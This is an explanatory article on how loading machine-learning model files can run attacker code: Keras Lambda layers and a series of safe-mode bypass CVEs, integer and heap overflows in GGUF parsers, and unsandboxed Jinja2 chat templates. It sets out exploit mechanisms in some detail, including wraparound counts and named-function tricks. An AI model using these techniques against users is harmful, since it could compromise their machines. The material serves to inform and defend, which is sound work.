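# Keras Lambda Layers and Code Execution in Model Formats Other Than Pickle

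## What a model file holds and how loading it can run code

Keras is an open-source Python library for building neural networks out of layers, and it has long been the main interface to Google's TensorFlow. Most layers do fixed arithmetic built into the library, but a Lambda layer runs a Python function that the model's author wrote. When the author saves the model, Keras can store the compiled function in the file, and loading the file later may run it. An author who is an attacker can use this to run code of their choice on the victim's computer, which is called arbitrary code execution.

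Lambda layers are one of several ways that loading a model file can run an attacker's code. Many people download trained models from model hubs instead of training their own. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) report that Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, hosts over 2.1 million models. The attacker in their analysis has no access to the victim's machine and cannot change its settings, so the attacker can only prepare a file, upload or send it, and wait for someone to load it.

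### Weights and the computation around them

A trained model has two main parts. The weights are the numbers that training has adjusted, often millions or billions of them. The architecture describes the computation by specifying which layers the model has and how they connect. Kovelamudi and Chollet (2023), in *Save, serialize, and export models*, also count the optimizer, losses and metrics as parts of a Keras model, but these matter mainly for further training.

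Turning these parts into a file is serialization, and rebuilding them from the file is deserialization. Some formats store both the weights and the architecture, so one loading command gives the user a working model. Others store only the weights, which the recipient loads into a network defined by code they already have. A weights-only file gives an attacker far fewer opportunities, though Digregorio and colleagues point out that part of the risk moves to the architecture code. The recipient still has to obtain that code, and running it from an unknown repository is no safer than loading a model from an unknown author.

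### Pickle, and why projects looked for something else

Pickle is Python's built-in serialization format, and the popular machine-learning libraries PyTorch and scikit-learn have both relied on it to save models. A pickle file can contain instructions to rebuild an object by calling a particular function or class with particular arguments. Python makes that call while loading the file, as the software security company Black Duck explains. An attacker can therefore name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply the command as its argument. Python's maintainers warn that the pickle module is not secure and tell users to unpickle only data they trust. Projects that wanted people to exchange models with strangers turned to formats built on JSON (a plain-text way of writing structured data) or on bare arrays of numbers, hoping that a file of data could not run code.

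### Three routes that need no pickle

That hope is only partly justified. The most direct way to make a file in the new format run code is to put code in it, as Lambda layers do. The file looks like a description of a model, but one of its fields contains a compiled function, which the loader restores. *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), from the CERT Coordination Center, which handles vulnerability reports, treats these layers as an example of a common weakness in systems that package data together with code, and compares them with pickle.

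A file can also name code instead of containing it. Keras describes each part of a model with a few text fields, including the name of a class and the Python module where the loader can find it. Keras' *Serialization utilities* documentation gives the example of an optimizer whose class is `Adam` and whose module is `keras.optimizers`, with further fields for settings such as a learning rate of 0.001. The loader finds the class and builds the optimizer. Before version 3.9, Keras would also import other modules that the file named, including modules outside Keras, and fetch whatever object had the given name. Python's standard library, which is already on the victim's computer, includes functions that run operating-system commands. An attacker can use one of these functions without supplying any code if the loader accepts it as a layer and calls it with arguments from the file. Digregorio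 and colleagues conclude that JSON offers no protection against this, because security depends on the checks between reading a name and using the object it refers to.

The remaining route works with pure data, but only if the program reading it has a bug. GGUF, a binary format for language models, is an example. A header file in ggml, the C/C++ library that reads it, sets out the layout: four identifying bytes, a version number, the number of tensors (arrays of weights), the number of key-value pairs, and then the pairs and the tensors themselves. Where a value is a list, its length comes before its elements. The loader uses numbers like these to decide how much memory to reserve, and an attacker can write any number there. If a faulty loader reserves room for 100 values and then copies in 1,000, the extra values overwrite whatever the program kept next in memory. This is a heap overflow,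 and C and C++ do not automatically check for it. If the program kept the address of a function there and later calls it, the attacker can control where execution goes. This attack usually takes more work than the other two, because it depends on how the program has arranged its memory, and a failed attempt may only crash the program.

### How Keras saves and restores a Lambda layer

An author can write a layer that halves its input as `Lambda(lambda x: x / 2)`, where the lowercase `lambda` introduces a Python function without a name. Keras' *Lambda layer* documentation has a similar example that squares its input. The developers recommend such layers for simple operations and quick experiments, but they warn that the saved form is "potentially unsafe".

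1. Python compiles `x / 2` to bytecode, the low-level instructions that the Python interpreter executes. This happens when the author defines the function, before Keras has anything to do with it.
2. When the author saves the model, a helper function in Keras' *generic_utils.py*, part of the Keras 2 source code, passes the bytecode to marshal, Python's internal format for compiled code. Marshal turns it into a string of bytes. The helper also collects the function's default argument values and any values that it has captured from the code around it.
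3. JSON can hold only text, so the helper rewrites the bytes in base64, an encoding that uses ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols.
4. Keras puts this text into the layer's entry in the model's configuration. In Keras' *lambda_layer.py*, the Keras 2 source file for the layer, the entry also has a field for the type of function, with the value `lambda`, and a field for the module that the function came from.
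5. When someone loads the model, Keras reads the text, decodes the base64, has marshal rebuild the bytecode, and wraps the bytecode in a new Python function. It then gives this function to a new Lambda layer. A Keras programmer left a comment just above this step in the source: "Unsafe deserialization from bytecode! Danger!"

The recipient now has a working function that behaves like the original. One of Keras' own tests saves a function that adds two numbers, restores it, calls it with 2 and 3, and checks that the result is 5. Nothing in these steps examines what the function does. A function that halves its input and also copies the user's access keys to a stranger's server would be saved and restored in the same way. *Understanding Model Threats*, Palo Alto Networks' reference for users of its model scanner, adds in its entry on Lambda layers that malicious code need not affect the model's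 performance, so the user may never notice it. The code has the same permissions as the program that loaded the model.

Digregorio and colleagues label this content as pickle in their table of formats, but the Keras source calls marshal. Unpickling can itself call functions, whereas marshal rebuilds the bytecode and Keras then calls the result. Marshal is still unsafe. Python's maintainers explain in the *marshal* documentation that the module exists mainly for Python's own files of compiled code. They did not design it to withstand malicious data, and they tell programmers never to use it on data from an untrusted source. Bytecode also changes between Python versions, so Keras' developers advise loading a Lambda layer only in the environment that saved it.

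Keras 3 stores bytecode only for functions without a name. For a named function, it stores the name and module, which the loader uses to look the function up. TensorFlow's documentation for *tfp.layers.util.serialize_function*, a tool modeled on the Lambda layer, justifies a similar split on the grounds that restoring functions from bytecode is unsafe. Looking functions up by name keeps foreign bytecode out of the file, but an attacker can misuse the same kind of lookup by naming a dangerous function.

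### The moment at which the code runs

Restoring a function does not run it. The helper that rebuilds the halving function returns it without calling it, and the new Lambda layer at first only inspects the function's argument names.

In Keras, a "functional" model is one defined as a graph of connected layers. To load a whole functional model, Keras 3 creates every layer, then reconnects them by calling each one on its inputs. At this stage the inputs are placeholders, which have a shape and a number type but no data. The halving layer was defined without an output shape, so Keras works the shape out by running the layer's function on a placeholder. The function therefore runs during loading, and again when the user applies the model to data. For H5 files, the older Keras format, Keras 3 creates the layers differently but then makes the same calls.

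*Keras model with Lambda Layers containing malicious code*, a description of the threat by the scanner company JFrog, also describes the code as running when the model is loaded. When a program rebuilds a single Lambda layer outside any model, however, the layer's function does not run until something calls the layer.

### Five formats compared

The formats below differ in how much of the computation they describe, and therefore in how much an attacker can put into them. The last column gives the program that usually reads each format, though other programs can open some of these files.

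| Format | What it stores | Can it carry code? | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5 | Architecture, weights and training settings in one HDF5 file; a weights-only version also exists | Yes, in whole-model files: marshal bytecode in Lambda layers | Keras |
| SavedModel | A graph of operations, weights and optional extra files | Yes: the graph is itself a program, and a Keras model can add Lambda bytecode | TensorFlow |
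| .keras | A ZIP archive with a JSON configuration and weights | Yes: Lambda bytecode as text, as well as names of functions and classes | Keras |
| GGUF | Weights, model settings, vocabulary data and usually a chat template | No Python bytecode, but the chat template is a small script | ggml and llama.cpp |
| Safetensors | Arrays of numbers and a short header | No | The safetensors library |

The `.keras` format is the only one of the five that came with a setting meant to block code. This setting, called safe mode, is on by default and rejects Lambda layers that contain bytecode.

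A SavedModel can be dangerous even without a Lambda layer, because TensorFlow executes the operations in the model's graph, and some of them do more than arithmetic. Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can misuse TensorFlow functions to access files and the network while a model makes predictions. Such an attack may not run until the victim uses the model. TensorFlow's security policy, which the CERT Coordination Center quotes, describes models as "practically programs that TensorFlow executes".

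A GGUF file can hold a complete model without its code because the program that reads the file, such as llama.cpp, already contains the code for each type of network it supports. The file supplies only the type, the settings and the numbers. Similarly, XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, can save its models as plain JSON because they all have the same basic structure, which the library provides. This approach is less flexible, since an author who invents a new kind of layer cannot ship it in a GGUF file and has to wait until someone adds it to the program that reads the file.

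The chat template is the only part of a GGUF file that resembles a program. It arranges a conversation into the exact text the model takes as input. The template is a script in the templating language Jinja2, according to NobodyWho, which makes software for running language models locally. What the script can do depends on the program that runs it. Safetensors files have no place for a script. They also don't store the model's architecture, so users still need model code from another source.

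### CVE numbers and severity scores

Most of the evidence about these formats comes from vulnerability reports, which refer to flaws by CVE number. A CVE is a public identifier made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2024-3660, which covers Lambda layers in older versions of Keras. It lets software makers, scanner companies and users know they are talking about the same flaw. Authorized organizations issue the numbers, and the maker of the software need not agree that there is a flaw. Google, for example, considered the behavior behind CVE-2024-3660 sufficiently documented and did not regard it as a vulnerability.

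Many reports also include a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, which reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow, but not how often anyone has used it. *PT-2026-55585 · Keras Team · Keras* (2026), an entry by the security company Positive Technologies, lists CVE-2026-12481, a flaw in how Keras 3.14.0 restores Lambda layers, with a score of 8.8, or "High". It rates the attack as simple and possible over a network without an account on the victim's system, but assumes that a user has to do something first, such as loading the file. It rates the potential damage to secrecy, data integrity and system availability as high.

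That last assumption lowers the score by a full point. Version 3.1 of CVSS adds a figure for impact to a figure for ease of attack and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. With the ratings above, impact is 5.87 and ease of attack is 2.84, which gives 8.8. If the attack needed no action by a user, ease of attack would rise to 3.89 and the total to 9.8, or "Critical". *CVE-2026-12481*, an entry on the same flaw by another security company, Averlon, has that score. Two scorers can agree on what a flaw does and still put it in different categories, and this is more likely with a malicious model file because it is harmless until somebody loads it.

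## Vulnerability reports with working demonstrations: Keras Lambda layers and safe mode

Before version 2.13, Keras restored the code in a Lambda layer without any check. An attacker could take a popular model, add a malicious Lambda layer and republish it. The CERT Coordination Center published this flaw as CVE-2024-3660 in April 2024, three months after notifying Google. The fix was already available in version 2.13, which TensorFlow (2023) announced on July 25, 2023. Digregorio and colleagues date the release to March 2023, but the announcement is the more reliable source.

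Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode, which blocks Lambda bytecode in `.keras` files. The check did not cover H5 files or SavedModels, so an attacker could bypass it by putting a malicious layer in an H5 file. The CERT Coordination Center advised users to upgrade, leave safe mode on, and use the `.keras` format to load other people's models and save their own. It told anyone running an older version in a sandbox (an isolated environment) to keep valuable data out of the sandbox.

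Even for `.keras` files, the check only looks for the label that Keras attaches to stored bytecode, as shown by the code in JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025). A Lambda layer that only refers to an existing function by name has no such label, so it passes.

Safe mode had flaws before 2025, but no CVEs. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras could load weights from `.npz` files, a rarely used alternative to HDF5, with pickle enabled. Keras' developers had already fixed this in January 2025 without an advisory. Someone had reported it in February 2024 to huntr, a site that pays for bug reports, but huntr appears to have rejected the report.

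Since March 2025, researchers have published several ways to run code despite safe mode. Where the table gives two versions, Keras fixed the vulnerability in two release lines.

| Flaw | What the attacker uses | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | A Python function from outside Keras | 3.9.0 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | A Keras function that downloads files | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9906 | A Keras function that switches safe mode off | 3.11.0 |
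| CVE-2025-9905 | An H5 file, for which the setting had no effect | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2025-49655 | A Keras layer that unpickles data | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2026-1462 | A Keras layer that loads a SavedModel | 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12481 | A program that rebuilds Lambda layers without setting safe mode | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |
| CVE-2026-12484 | The same gap, with the layer that unpickles data | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |

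### Functions from outside Keras

Keras' developers designed safe mode to stop code inside the model file. CVE-2025-1550 covers attacks in which the file only names a function already on the victim's computer. Digregorio and colleagues found that if the name given for a layer led to an ordinary Python function, Keras made no further checks. The attacker could supply the function's arguments through the part of the configuration that connects the layers. The researchers' demonstration opened a command shell while the model was loading.

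JFrog reached the same result with a Lambda layer that referred to a function by name. Keras always passes a tensor as the function's first argument, and all other arguments must be passed by name. Many dangerous functions don't work under those restrictions, but JFrog found one in Python's standard library that does and used it to run a shell command with safe mode on. Another researcher, Peng Zhou, reported the problem independently.

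GitLab's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), an entry in the software company's advisory database, lists every version from 3.0.0 up to 3.9.0 as affected. Version 3.9.0, released on March 4, 2025, added an allowlist that let Keras fetch functions and classes by module name only from `keras`, `keras_hub`, `keras_cv` and `keras_nlp`, and not from Python's standard library.

### Keras' own functions

The allowlist treated everything in those four packages as harmless, whatever arguments the file supplied. JFrog published a counterexample eight days after the release. Keras has a utility that downloads a file, and an attacker could use a malicious model to specify both the web address and the destination folder. They could put their own key in the folder that controls remote logins, then log in to the victim's machine. The flaw became CVE-2025-8747. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), an entry in a public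 database of open-source flaws, describes the immediate effect as overwriting files, which in many cases can lead to code execution.

Digregorio and colleagues found a more direct route, CVE-2025-9906. Their file called an internal Keras function that switched safe mode off partway through a single ordinary loading command, even though the user had left it on. According to *CVE-2025-9906 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the same archive can then use a Lambda layer to run arbitrary Python code.

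Version 3.11.0 fixed both flaws. Keras now fetches an object by name only if it belongs to a class that Keras is meant to save, such as layers, and the developers also blocked several internal utilities by name. GitLab adds that Keras now applies safe mode before reading any configuration from the file, and that the configuration can no longer change the setting. OSV lists other measures that JFrog's researcher had suggested: an option to refuse every Lambda layer, an audit of the four packages for dangerous functions, and a user-written list of permitted functions. Refusing every Lambda layer would have suited the many users who never need one, and would not have required finding every dangerous function in advance.

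One unsafe entry makes an allowlist unsafe, so Keras' developers have to check whether an attacker who controls the arguments of any listed function or class could do harm with it. They have to check again whenever they add something. Digregorio and colleagues compare this with ONNX, a model format that allows only a limited set of predefined mathematical operations. ONNX requires much less checking, but it supports fewer kinds of model and is far less suitable for further training.

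### The setting that H5 files ignored

CVE-2025-9905 was simpler to exploit. When a user loaded an H5 file with `safe_mode=True`, Keras accepted the setting but never passed it to the older loader, so it had no effect. An ordinary Lambda layer containing malicious bytecode then ran as it had before Keras 2.13.

Keras' documentation already stated that safe mode applied only to the newer format, and the CERT Coordination Center had warned about H5 files in 2024. Digregorio and colleagues objected that Keras gave no warning or error, so a user who had asked for safe loading had good reason to think it was on. Version 3.11.3 passes the setting to the older loader and applies the same restrictions, including those from 3.11.0, to Lambda layers in both formats.

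### Layers that load pickle data or a SavedModel

The Keras layer `TorchModuleWrapper` holds a component built in PyTorch. *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model*, a report by the AI security company HiddenLayer, confirms that this layer passed data to pickle. Keras stored the component as text in the configuration and, on loading, passed it to PyTorch with unrestricted unpickling, even in safe mode. Because the layer is part of Keras, a rule that admits only Keras' own layers does not stop it.

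This flaw, CVE-2025-49655, first appeared in version 3.11.0, the same release that closed the two routes through Keras' own functions. NVD's *CVE-2025-49655 Detail* lists versions from 3.11.0 up to, but not including, 3.11.3 as affected. HiddenLayer reported the flaw on July 30, 2025, and Keras published a fix two weeks later. HiddenLayer's researchers also triggered it by loading a model from a Hugging Face repository, so the victim does not have to download a file first.

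`TFSMLayer` does a similar job for TensorFlow by loading a SavedModel from a path written in the configuration. OSV's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-1462, in version 3.13.0. Keras loaded the external SavedModel regardless of safe mode, and the attacker's code ran when the victim used the model to make predictions. The attacker has to put the SavedModel somewhere the victim's computer can reach.

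The outside SavedModel can do this because its graph is itself a program. Zhu and colleagues showed this at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy with TensorAbuse, an attack that uses TensorFlow's own functions.

Keras' developers responded by blocking `TFSMLayer` from loading in safe mode. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, users must now turn safe mode off or enable unsafe loading for the whole program to load the layer. NewReleases' *pypi keras 3.12.1* lists the same change for the older release line.

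### When nobody has set safe mode

Safe mode in Keras can be on, off or unset. The usual loading command turns it on, but when a program rebuilds layers directly from a configuration, safe mode stays unset unless the programmer specifies a value. MITRE's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in keras-team/keras* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-12481, explains that Keras 3.14.0 treated "unset" as "off". Corgea, a security company, traces this to a check that raised an error only if the value counted as true. When safe mode was unset, Keras therefore restored any bytecode in the configuration.

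Programs that accept layer configurations from strangers, such as a web service that builds models from uploaded JSON, are the most exposed. MITRE's record also lists the function that clones a model, but that function copies a model already in memory, so an attacker would have to get a malicious layer there some other way. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) lists all versions before 3.12.3 and versions 3.13.0 to 3.14.1 as affected. According to Corgea, version 3.15.0 treats an unset value as "on".

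The same gap existed in `TorchModuleWrapper` and became CVE-2026-12484 in July 2026. OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) is inconsistent about the fix. It describes version 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but its list of affected versions ends at 3.14.1. Both flaws matter only outside the normal loading command, so they are less of a threat to someone who just downloads and opens a model.

### Files and weights that safe mode does not cover

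A malicious model can do harm without running code. Keras' `StringLookup` layer uses a vocabulary to convert words to numbers, and the layer's configuration can give the vocabulary as a file path or a remote address. GitLab's *CVE-2025-12058* (2025) describes how a malicious model could use this to make Keras read a private file or contact another server, even with safe mode on.

Attackers could also exploit the way Keras loaded weights. HDF5 files can refer to data stored in other files, and Keras used to follow these references. A malicious model could therefore load the contents of a file on the victim's computer into its weights, and the attacker might recover those contents from the model's predictions or from a copy of the model that the victim saved and shared. GitLab notes in its entry on this flaw, CVE-2026-1669, that safe mode covers only the rebuilding of objects and does not affect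 how Keras reads weights. Keras blocked the references in 3.12.1 and 3.13.2, but the fix missed a related HDF5 feature, and a further advisory followed.

Excluding duplicates, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists one advisory from 2024, seven from 2025 and eleven from 2026 up to late November. Three of the 2026 advisories concern layers that can run an attacker's code: `TFSMLayer`, Lambda and `TorchModuleWrapper`. The other eight involve reading or writing files that Keras shouldn't, or using up the computer's memory. The rise is probably due as much to the number of people looking for flaws as to the state of the code.

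### Is safe mode a security boundary?

A security boundary is a line that a software maker commits to defending, so any way across it is a vulnerability to fix. Google and the CERT Coordination Center first disagreed over whether CVE-2024-3660 was such a vulnerability. Google thought the warning in TensorFlow's security policy that models are practically programs was enough. The CERT Coordination Center published the flaw with a CVE number anyway, to give users a clear reason to upgrade.

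It also argued that many people who download models have never learned of that policy. They may assume that a trusted library runs only its own code, and that a model only computes predictions and doesn't do things like contact the network. The center asked developers to make their software match these expectations more closely where they could, for instance by allowing only a safe subset of the programming language or by cutting off network access.

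Google's security team at first handled the safe mode bypasses as vulnerabilities, but changed its mind over the reuse of Keras' own functions. When Digregorio and colleagues reported the H5 problem, the team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and told them it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". It conceded that the name might be poor. In a private exchange about one of the Keras reports, the team explained that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code."

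The team added that it did not speak for Keras' developers. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) also records that Google's bounty program sent the reporter to the developers. They accepted the report and fixed the flaw, and Google assigned it a CVE number.

The history of safe mode supports Google on the technical question. The format is supposed to rebuild almost any Keras model, and researchers kept finding parts of Keras that did something dangerous when a stranger chose the settings. But the fixes were still worth making. The H5 fix closed the easiest attack, which needed only an ordinary Lambda layer. The CERT Coordination Center's point about expectations also applies more strongly to an option that is called "safe" and is on by default. When loading a stranger's model, it is sensible to leave safe mode on and also run the model in a sandbox. JFrog, which sells scanning, recommends both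 sandboxing and scanning.

### Severity scores and signs of real attacks

CVE-2025-1550 has a CVSS score of 9.8 in GitLab's database and 7.3 from Google. GitLab's entry uses CVSS version 3.1 and assumes a network attack that requires no user action. This assumption fits a server that automatically loads uploaded models better than a person who has to find and open the file.

Google's lower score probably assumes a harder attack. Google also gave 7.3 to CVE-2025-9905, which OSV's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025) rates as a local attack that requires a basic account on the machine and some action by the user. Under version 3.1, these ratings reduce the figure for ease of attack from 3.89 to 1.34, while the figure for impact stays at 5.87, and the total rounds up to 7.3. CIRCL's *GHSA-77wq-646f-jrm2* (2025), from Luxembourg's computer security response center, lists ratings for the same flaw under the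 newer version 4.0, which also assume local access and user involvement. The gap between 9.8 and 7.3 therefore need not reflect disagreement about the damage, which is total in either case.

Anyone can repeat a working demonstration to check whether an attack succeeds on a particular version of Keras, but the demonstration doesn't show how often attackers use the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a brief assessment of exploitation to many CVE records. In MITRE's *Arbitary Code execution in Keras load_model()* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-9905, CISA listed exploitation as "none" the day after publication. For CVE-2026-12481 it chose "poc", meaning a proof of concept existed. CISA made both assessments within days of publication, so they would not reflect later attacks.

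The number of reports doesn't indicate the number of attacks. huntr's list of submissions up to May 2026, *keras-team / keras*, shows dozens of reports but only two payments, one of them $900 for CVE-2026-1462. Most of the others are duplicates, spam, pending or withdrawn. Two pending reports allege another safe mode bypass, through a component of `keras_hub`, one of the four packages on the 2025 allowlist.

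## Code audits: memory errors in GGUF parsers

The attacks on Keras don't work on GGUF files, so an attacker who can't use the chat template needs a bug in the program that reads the file. Most such programs rely on C and C++ code from ggml or from llama.cpp, which includes its own copy of ggml. Many other products build on this code, including Ollama, a popular tool for running language models locally, so a single bug can affect many users.

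### How a loader reads a GGUF file

Talos, Cisco's security research group, reproduced the loader's source code in its report on a flaw from 2024, CVE-2024-21825. At that time ggml read a file in this order:

1. The loader reads the header, which gives the number of tensors and the number of key-value pairs as 64-bit numbers.
2. It reserves memory for all the key-value pairs at once. For each pair, it reads the key, a code for the type of value, and the value. For a list, it also reads a code for the type of the elements.
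3. It reserves memory for the descriptions of the tensors. Each description gives a name, the number of dimensions, the size of each dimension, the type of number, and the position of the tensor's data in the file.
4. It uses these descriptions to find the weights, which make up the rest of the file.

The loader stores each key-value pair in a fixed-size record of 48 bytes and each tensor entry in one of 88 bytes. Text can have any length, so the loader puts it in a separate block of memory and keeps only its address in the record. The loader calculates how much memory the records need by multiplying the count in the file by the size of one record.

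### When the multiplication wraps round

The loader stores the result of this multiplication in 64 bits, which can hold numbers up to 2^64 − 1. A larger result wraps round to zero and continues from there. This is called an integer overflow, and it happens in C without warning. An attacker can therefore choose an enormous count that makes the calculated size tiny.

*GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, Archibald's account of an audit by the data and AI company Databricks, describes a file whose number of key-value pairs is set to 384,307,168,202,282,330. At 48 bytes each, the pairs would need 18,446,744,073,709,551,840 bytes, which is 224 more than 2^64. The total wraps around at 2^64, so the loader reserves only 224 bytes. The first four pairs take up 192 of these, and the last 16 bytes of the fifth pair are written outside the block.

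The loop would write hundreds of quadrillions of records, but the file ends after 1,280 pairs, so the next read fails and the loop stops. By then the loader has written about 61,000 bytes into a 224-byte space.

A loader can prevent this by dividing before it multiplies. Dividing 2^64 − 1 by 48 gives a largest safe count of 384,307,168,202,282,325, and the loader can reject any file with a higher count, such as Databricks' file, which exceeds the limit by five.

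### Two audits in early 2024

Databricks found six flaws, one of which has no CVE number. In every case the loader trusted a number from the file.

| CVE | Number taken from the file | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-25664 | Number of key-value pairs | Multiplying by the record size wraps round |
| CVE-2024-25665 | Length of a piece of text | Adding 1 to the largest possible length gives zero |
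| CVE-2024-25666 | Number of tensors | Multiplying by the record size wraps round |
| CVE-2024-25667 | Number of elements in a list | Multiplying by the element size wraps round |
| CVE-2024-25668 | Number of strings in a list | Multiplying by the record size wraps round |
| None | Code for the type of element | The loader looks up the element size outside its own table |

Databricks reported the flaws on January 23, 2024, and ggml's developers merged the fixes six days later.

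Talos first contacted the developers on the day of the patch and published its findings a month later. Its CVE-2024-21825 is the flaw that Databricks reported as CVE-2024-25668. Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library header.n_tensors heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) describes the unchecked tensor count of CVE-2024-25666. Talos acknowledges that Databricks found both flaws independently at about the same time. The two audits therefore found fewer distinct flaws than their combined CVE count. The overlap also suggests that the flaws were easy to find, which fits Archibald's remark that the code did almost no bounds checking.

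Another flaw, CVE-2024-21802, came from a missing bounds check rather than a multiplication. According to Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library info->ne heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024), the loader had four slots for the sizes of a tensor's dimensions but never checked that the file specified four or fewer dimensions. If the file specified more, the loader wrote past the slots and, with enough dimensions, past the end of the heap block. Talos says Databricks also reported this flaw, although Archibald's account does not describe it.

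### From corrupted memory to code execution

Both audits demonstrated memory corruption. Archibald's file made the program fail a memory check and abort. Talos ran llama.cpp with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it makes an invalid memory access, and found that the loader wrote outside the blocks it had reserved. Neither published a file that ran code of the attacker's choice. Archibald calls the overflows "fairly easy to exploit", and Talos says they can lead to code execution, but these are expert judgments. The Keras researchers had stronger evidence because their files opened a command shell.

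To get from a crash to code execution, an attacker would first need a function's address, or something equally useful, to be stored next to the overflowing block. Archibald points out that the order of entries in the file gives the attacker a good deal of influence over how the loader arranges its memory. The program must then use the altered address before the damage crashes it. The attacker also has to know which address to write, but modern operating systems usually load programs at random addresses, which someone preparing a file in advance can't know.

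Gerste's *Ollama Remote Code Execution* shows how much this last obstacle matters. Gerste, a researcher at the code-analysis company Sonar, built a GGUF file of a few kilobytes that let an attacker run system commands through Ollama. The flaw was in Ollama's own code for one family of models, not in the GGUF parser. The code used layer numbers from the file's metadata as positions in a list without checking that the list was long enough. An attacker needed access to Ollama's API to load the model and send it prompts.

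The demonstration worked only on a copy of Ollama that Gerste had compiled without support for loading the program at a random address, a protection that Ollama's official releases have. Because Ollama reads the model file as soon as it starts the process that runs the model, an attacker has almost no chance to discover the addresses first. Gerste thought the official releases could be attacked another way but did not try to build such an attack. Ollama's developers had already removed the faulty code in version 0.7.0, two days before Gerste reported it in May 2025.

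### The same kind of error in later versions

Reports of memory errors continued after the 2024 patches. In June 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) described an overflow in the llama.cpp code that loads a model's vocabulary from a GGUF file. A month later, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) reported another integer overflow in the parser itself, which the developers had moved to a new file, `gguf.cpp`. This overflow could make the program read or write outside its reserved memory.

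The developers fixed CVE-2025-53630 in llama.cpp's copy of ggml, but the fix did not immediately reach the separate ggml library. The Linux distribution Debian packages the two separately, and the newest llama.cpp would not build with the older ggml, so Debian's maintainer had to ask the developers to update the library (*Bug#1109124*, 2025).

The fix was also incomplete. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), it did not cover some areas of the same function, so an attacker could still make the loader reserve too little memory and write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end. The developers fixed this in build b8146. VulDB's *ggml-org llama.cpp up to 55abc39/up to 55d4206c8 GGUF File Parser ggml_nbytes heap-based* lists another heap overflow, CVE-2026-33298, in the function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes. A parser performs many such calculations on numbers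 from the file, and a missing check on any one of them can allow an overflow.

A flaw in how Ollama read GGUF files could leak private data, but it did not allow code execution. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) explains that Ollama before version 0.17.1 accepted files in which the stated position and size of a tensor went beyond the data in the file. Ollama then read whatever came next in the server's memory, and a remote attacker could retrieve it without logging in. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), from the security company that found the flaw, estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. The CERT Coordination Center describes a very similar leak as CVE-2026-5757, so the two CVE numbers may overlap, as the Databricks and Talos ones do.

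The harm an unchecked number can cause depends partly on the programming language. Part of Ollama is written in Go, which checks array bounds while a program runs. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-65315* reports that Ollama's Go parser also reserved memory based on counts in the file without checking them against the file's size. A file smaller than a kilobyte could crash the whole server, but the entry does not report any overwritten memory.

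### How llama.cpp's developers handle reports

In May 2026 an anonymous auditor posted six more findings to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026) rates one critical. A setting for the spacing of tensor data had no upper limit, so a calculation could wrap around and send the loader to the wrong place in the file. This affects only 32-bit systems, which few people use for language models. The other findings include possible divisions by zero and limits that still allow about a billion characters in a string and a billion elements in a list. The auditor also found that the Python tool for reading GGUF files lacked the check on dimensions that the C++ parser now has. As a result, the Python tool tries to read about 32 GB, but this does not cause a heap overflow.

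The advisory gives the same date for discovery and publication and lists no contact with the developers, who do not appear to have replied publicly. It is weaker evidence than the 2024 audits, which led to confirmed fixes.

llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, in a version from early 2026, asked for private reports with a working demonstration and at least 90 days to prepare a fix. It refused reports written entirely by AI and explained that volunteers maintain the project. Its advice on models from unknown sources was to always run them in a sandbox. The policy accepted reports about the ggml code, which includes the GGUF parser, so it went further than Google did for Keras' safe mode. But it also stated that nothing covered by its safety advice counted as a vulnerability, and that advice covers untrusted models. This leaves some doubt about how the developers would classify a malicious file.

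The reporting rules seem to have changed by the summer. *llama.cpp / GGML — Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, an anonymous researcher's report on Hugging Face, says the project had disabled private reporting and wanted patches submitted in public. Corona (2026) filed a public issue about an unrelated flaw in July, and said in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* that this followed the project's instructions. Public reports can speed up a fix, but they reveal the flaw to attackers before users have a patch.

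*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes ten flaws that Cyera found in llama.cpp and began reporting in July 2025. The developers closed several reports without a fix, and five flaws remained in the build that Cyera checked on June 1, 2026. The audit covered three areas, one of which was GGUF metadata. Cyera achieved code execution through sample code for Android apps, which could free memory while another part of the program was still using it. That attack depends on timing, so it does not show that a malicious GGUF file can execute code.

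### Chat templates in GGUF metadata

An attacker may not need a memory error if the GGUF file has a chat template. In CVE-2024-34359, the template could run arbitrary Python code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* traces the flaw to llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. When the package loaded a model, it took the template from the file's metadata and passed it to the templating library Jinja2 without a sandbox. It then ran the template each time it prepared a prompt.

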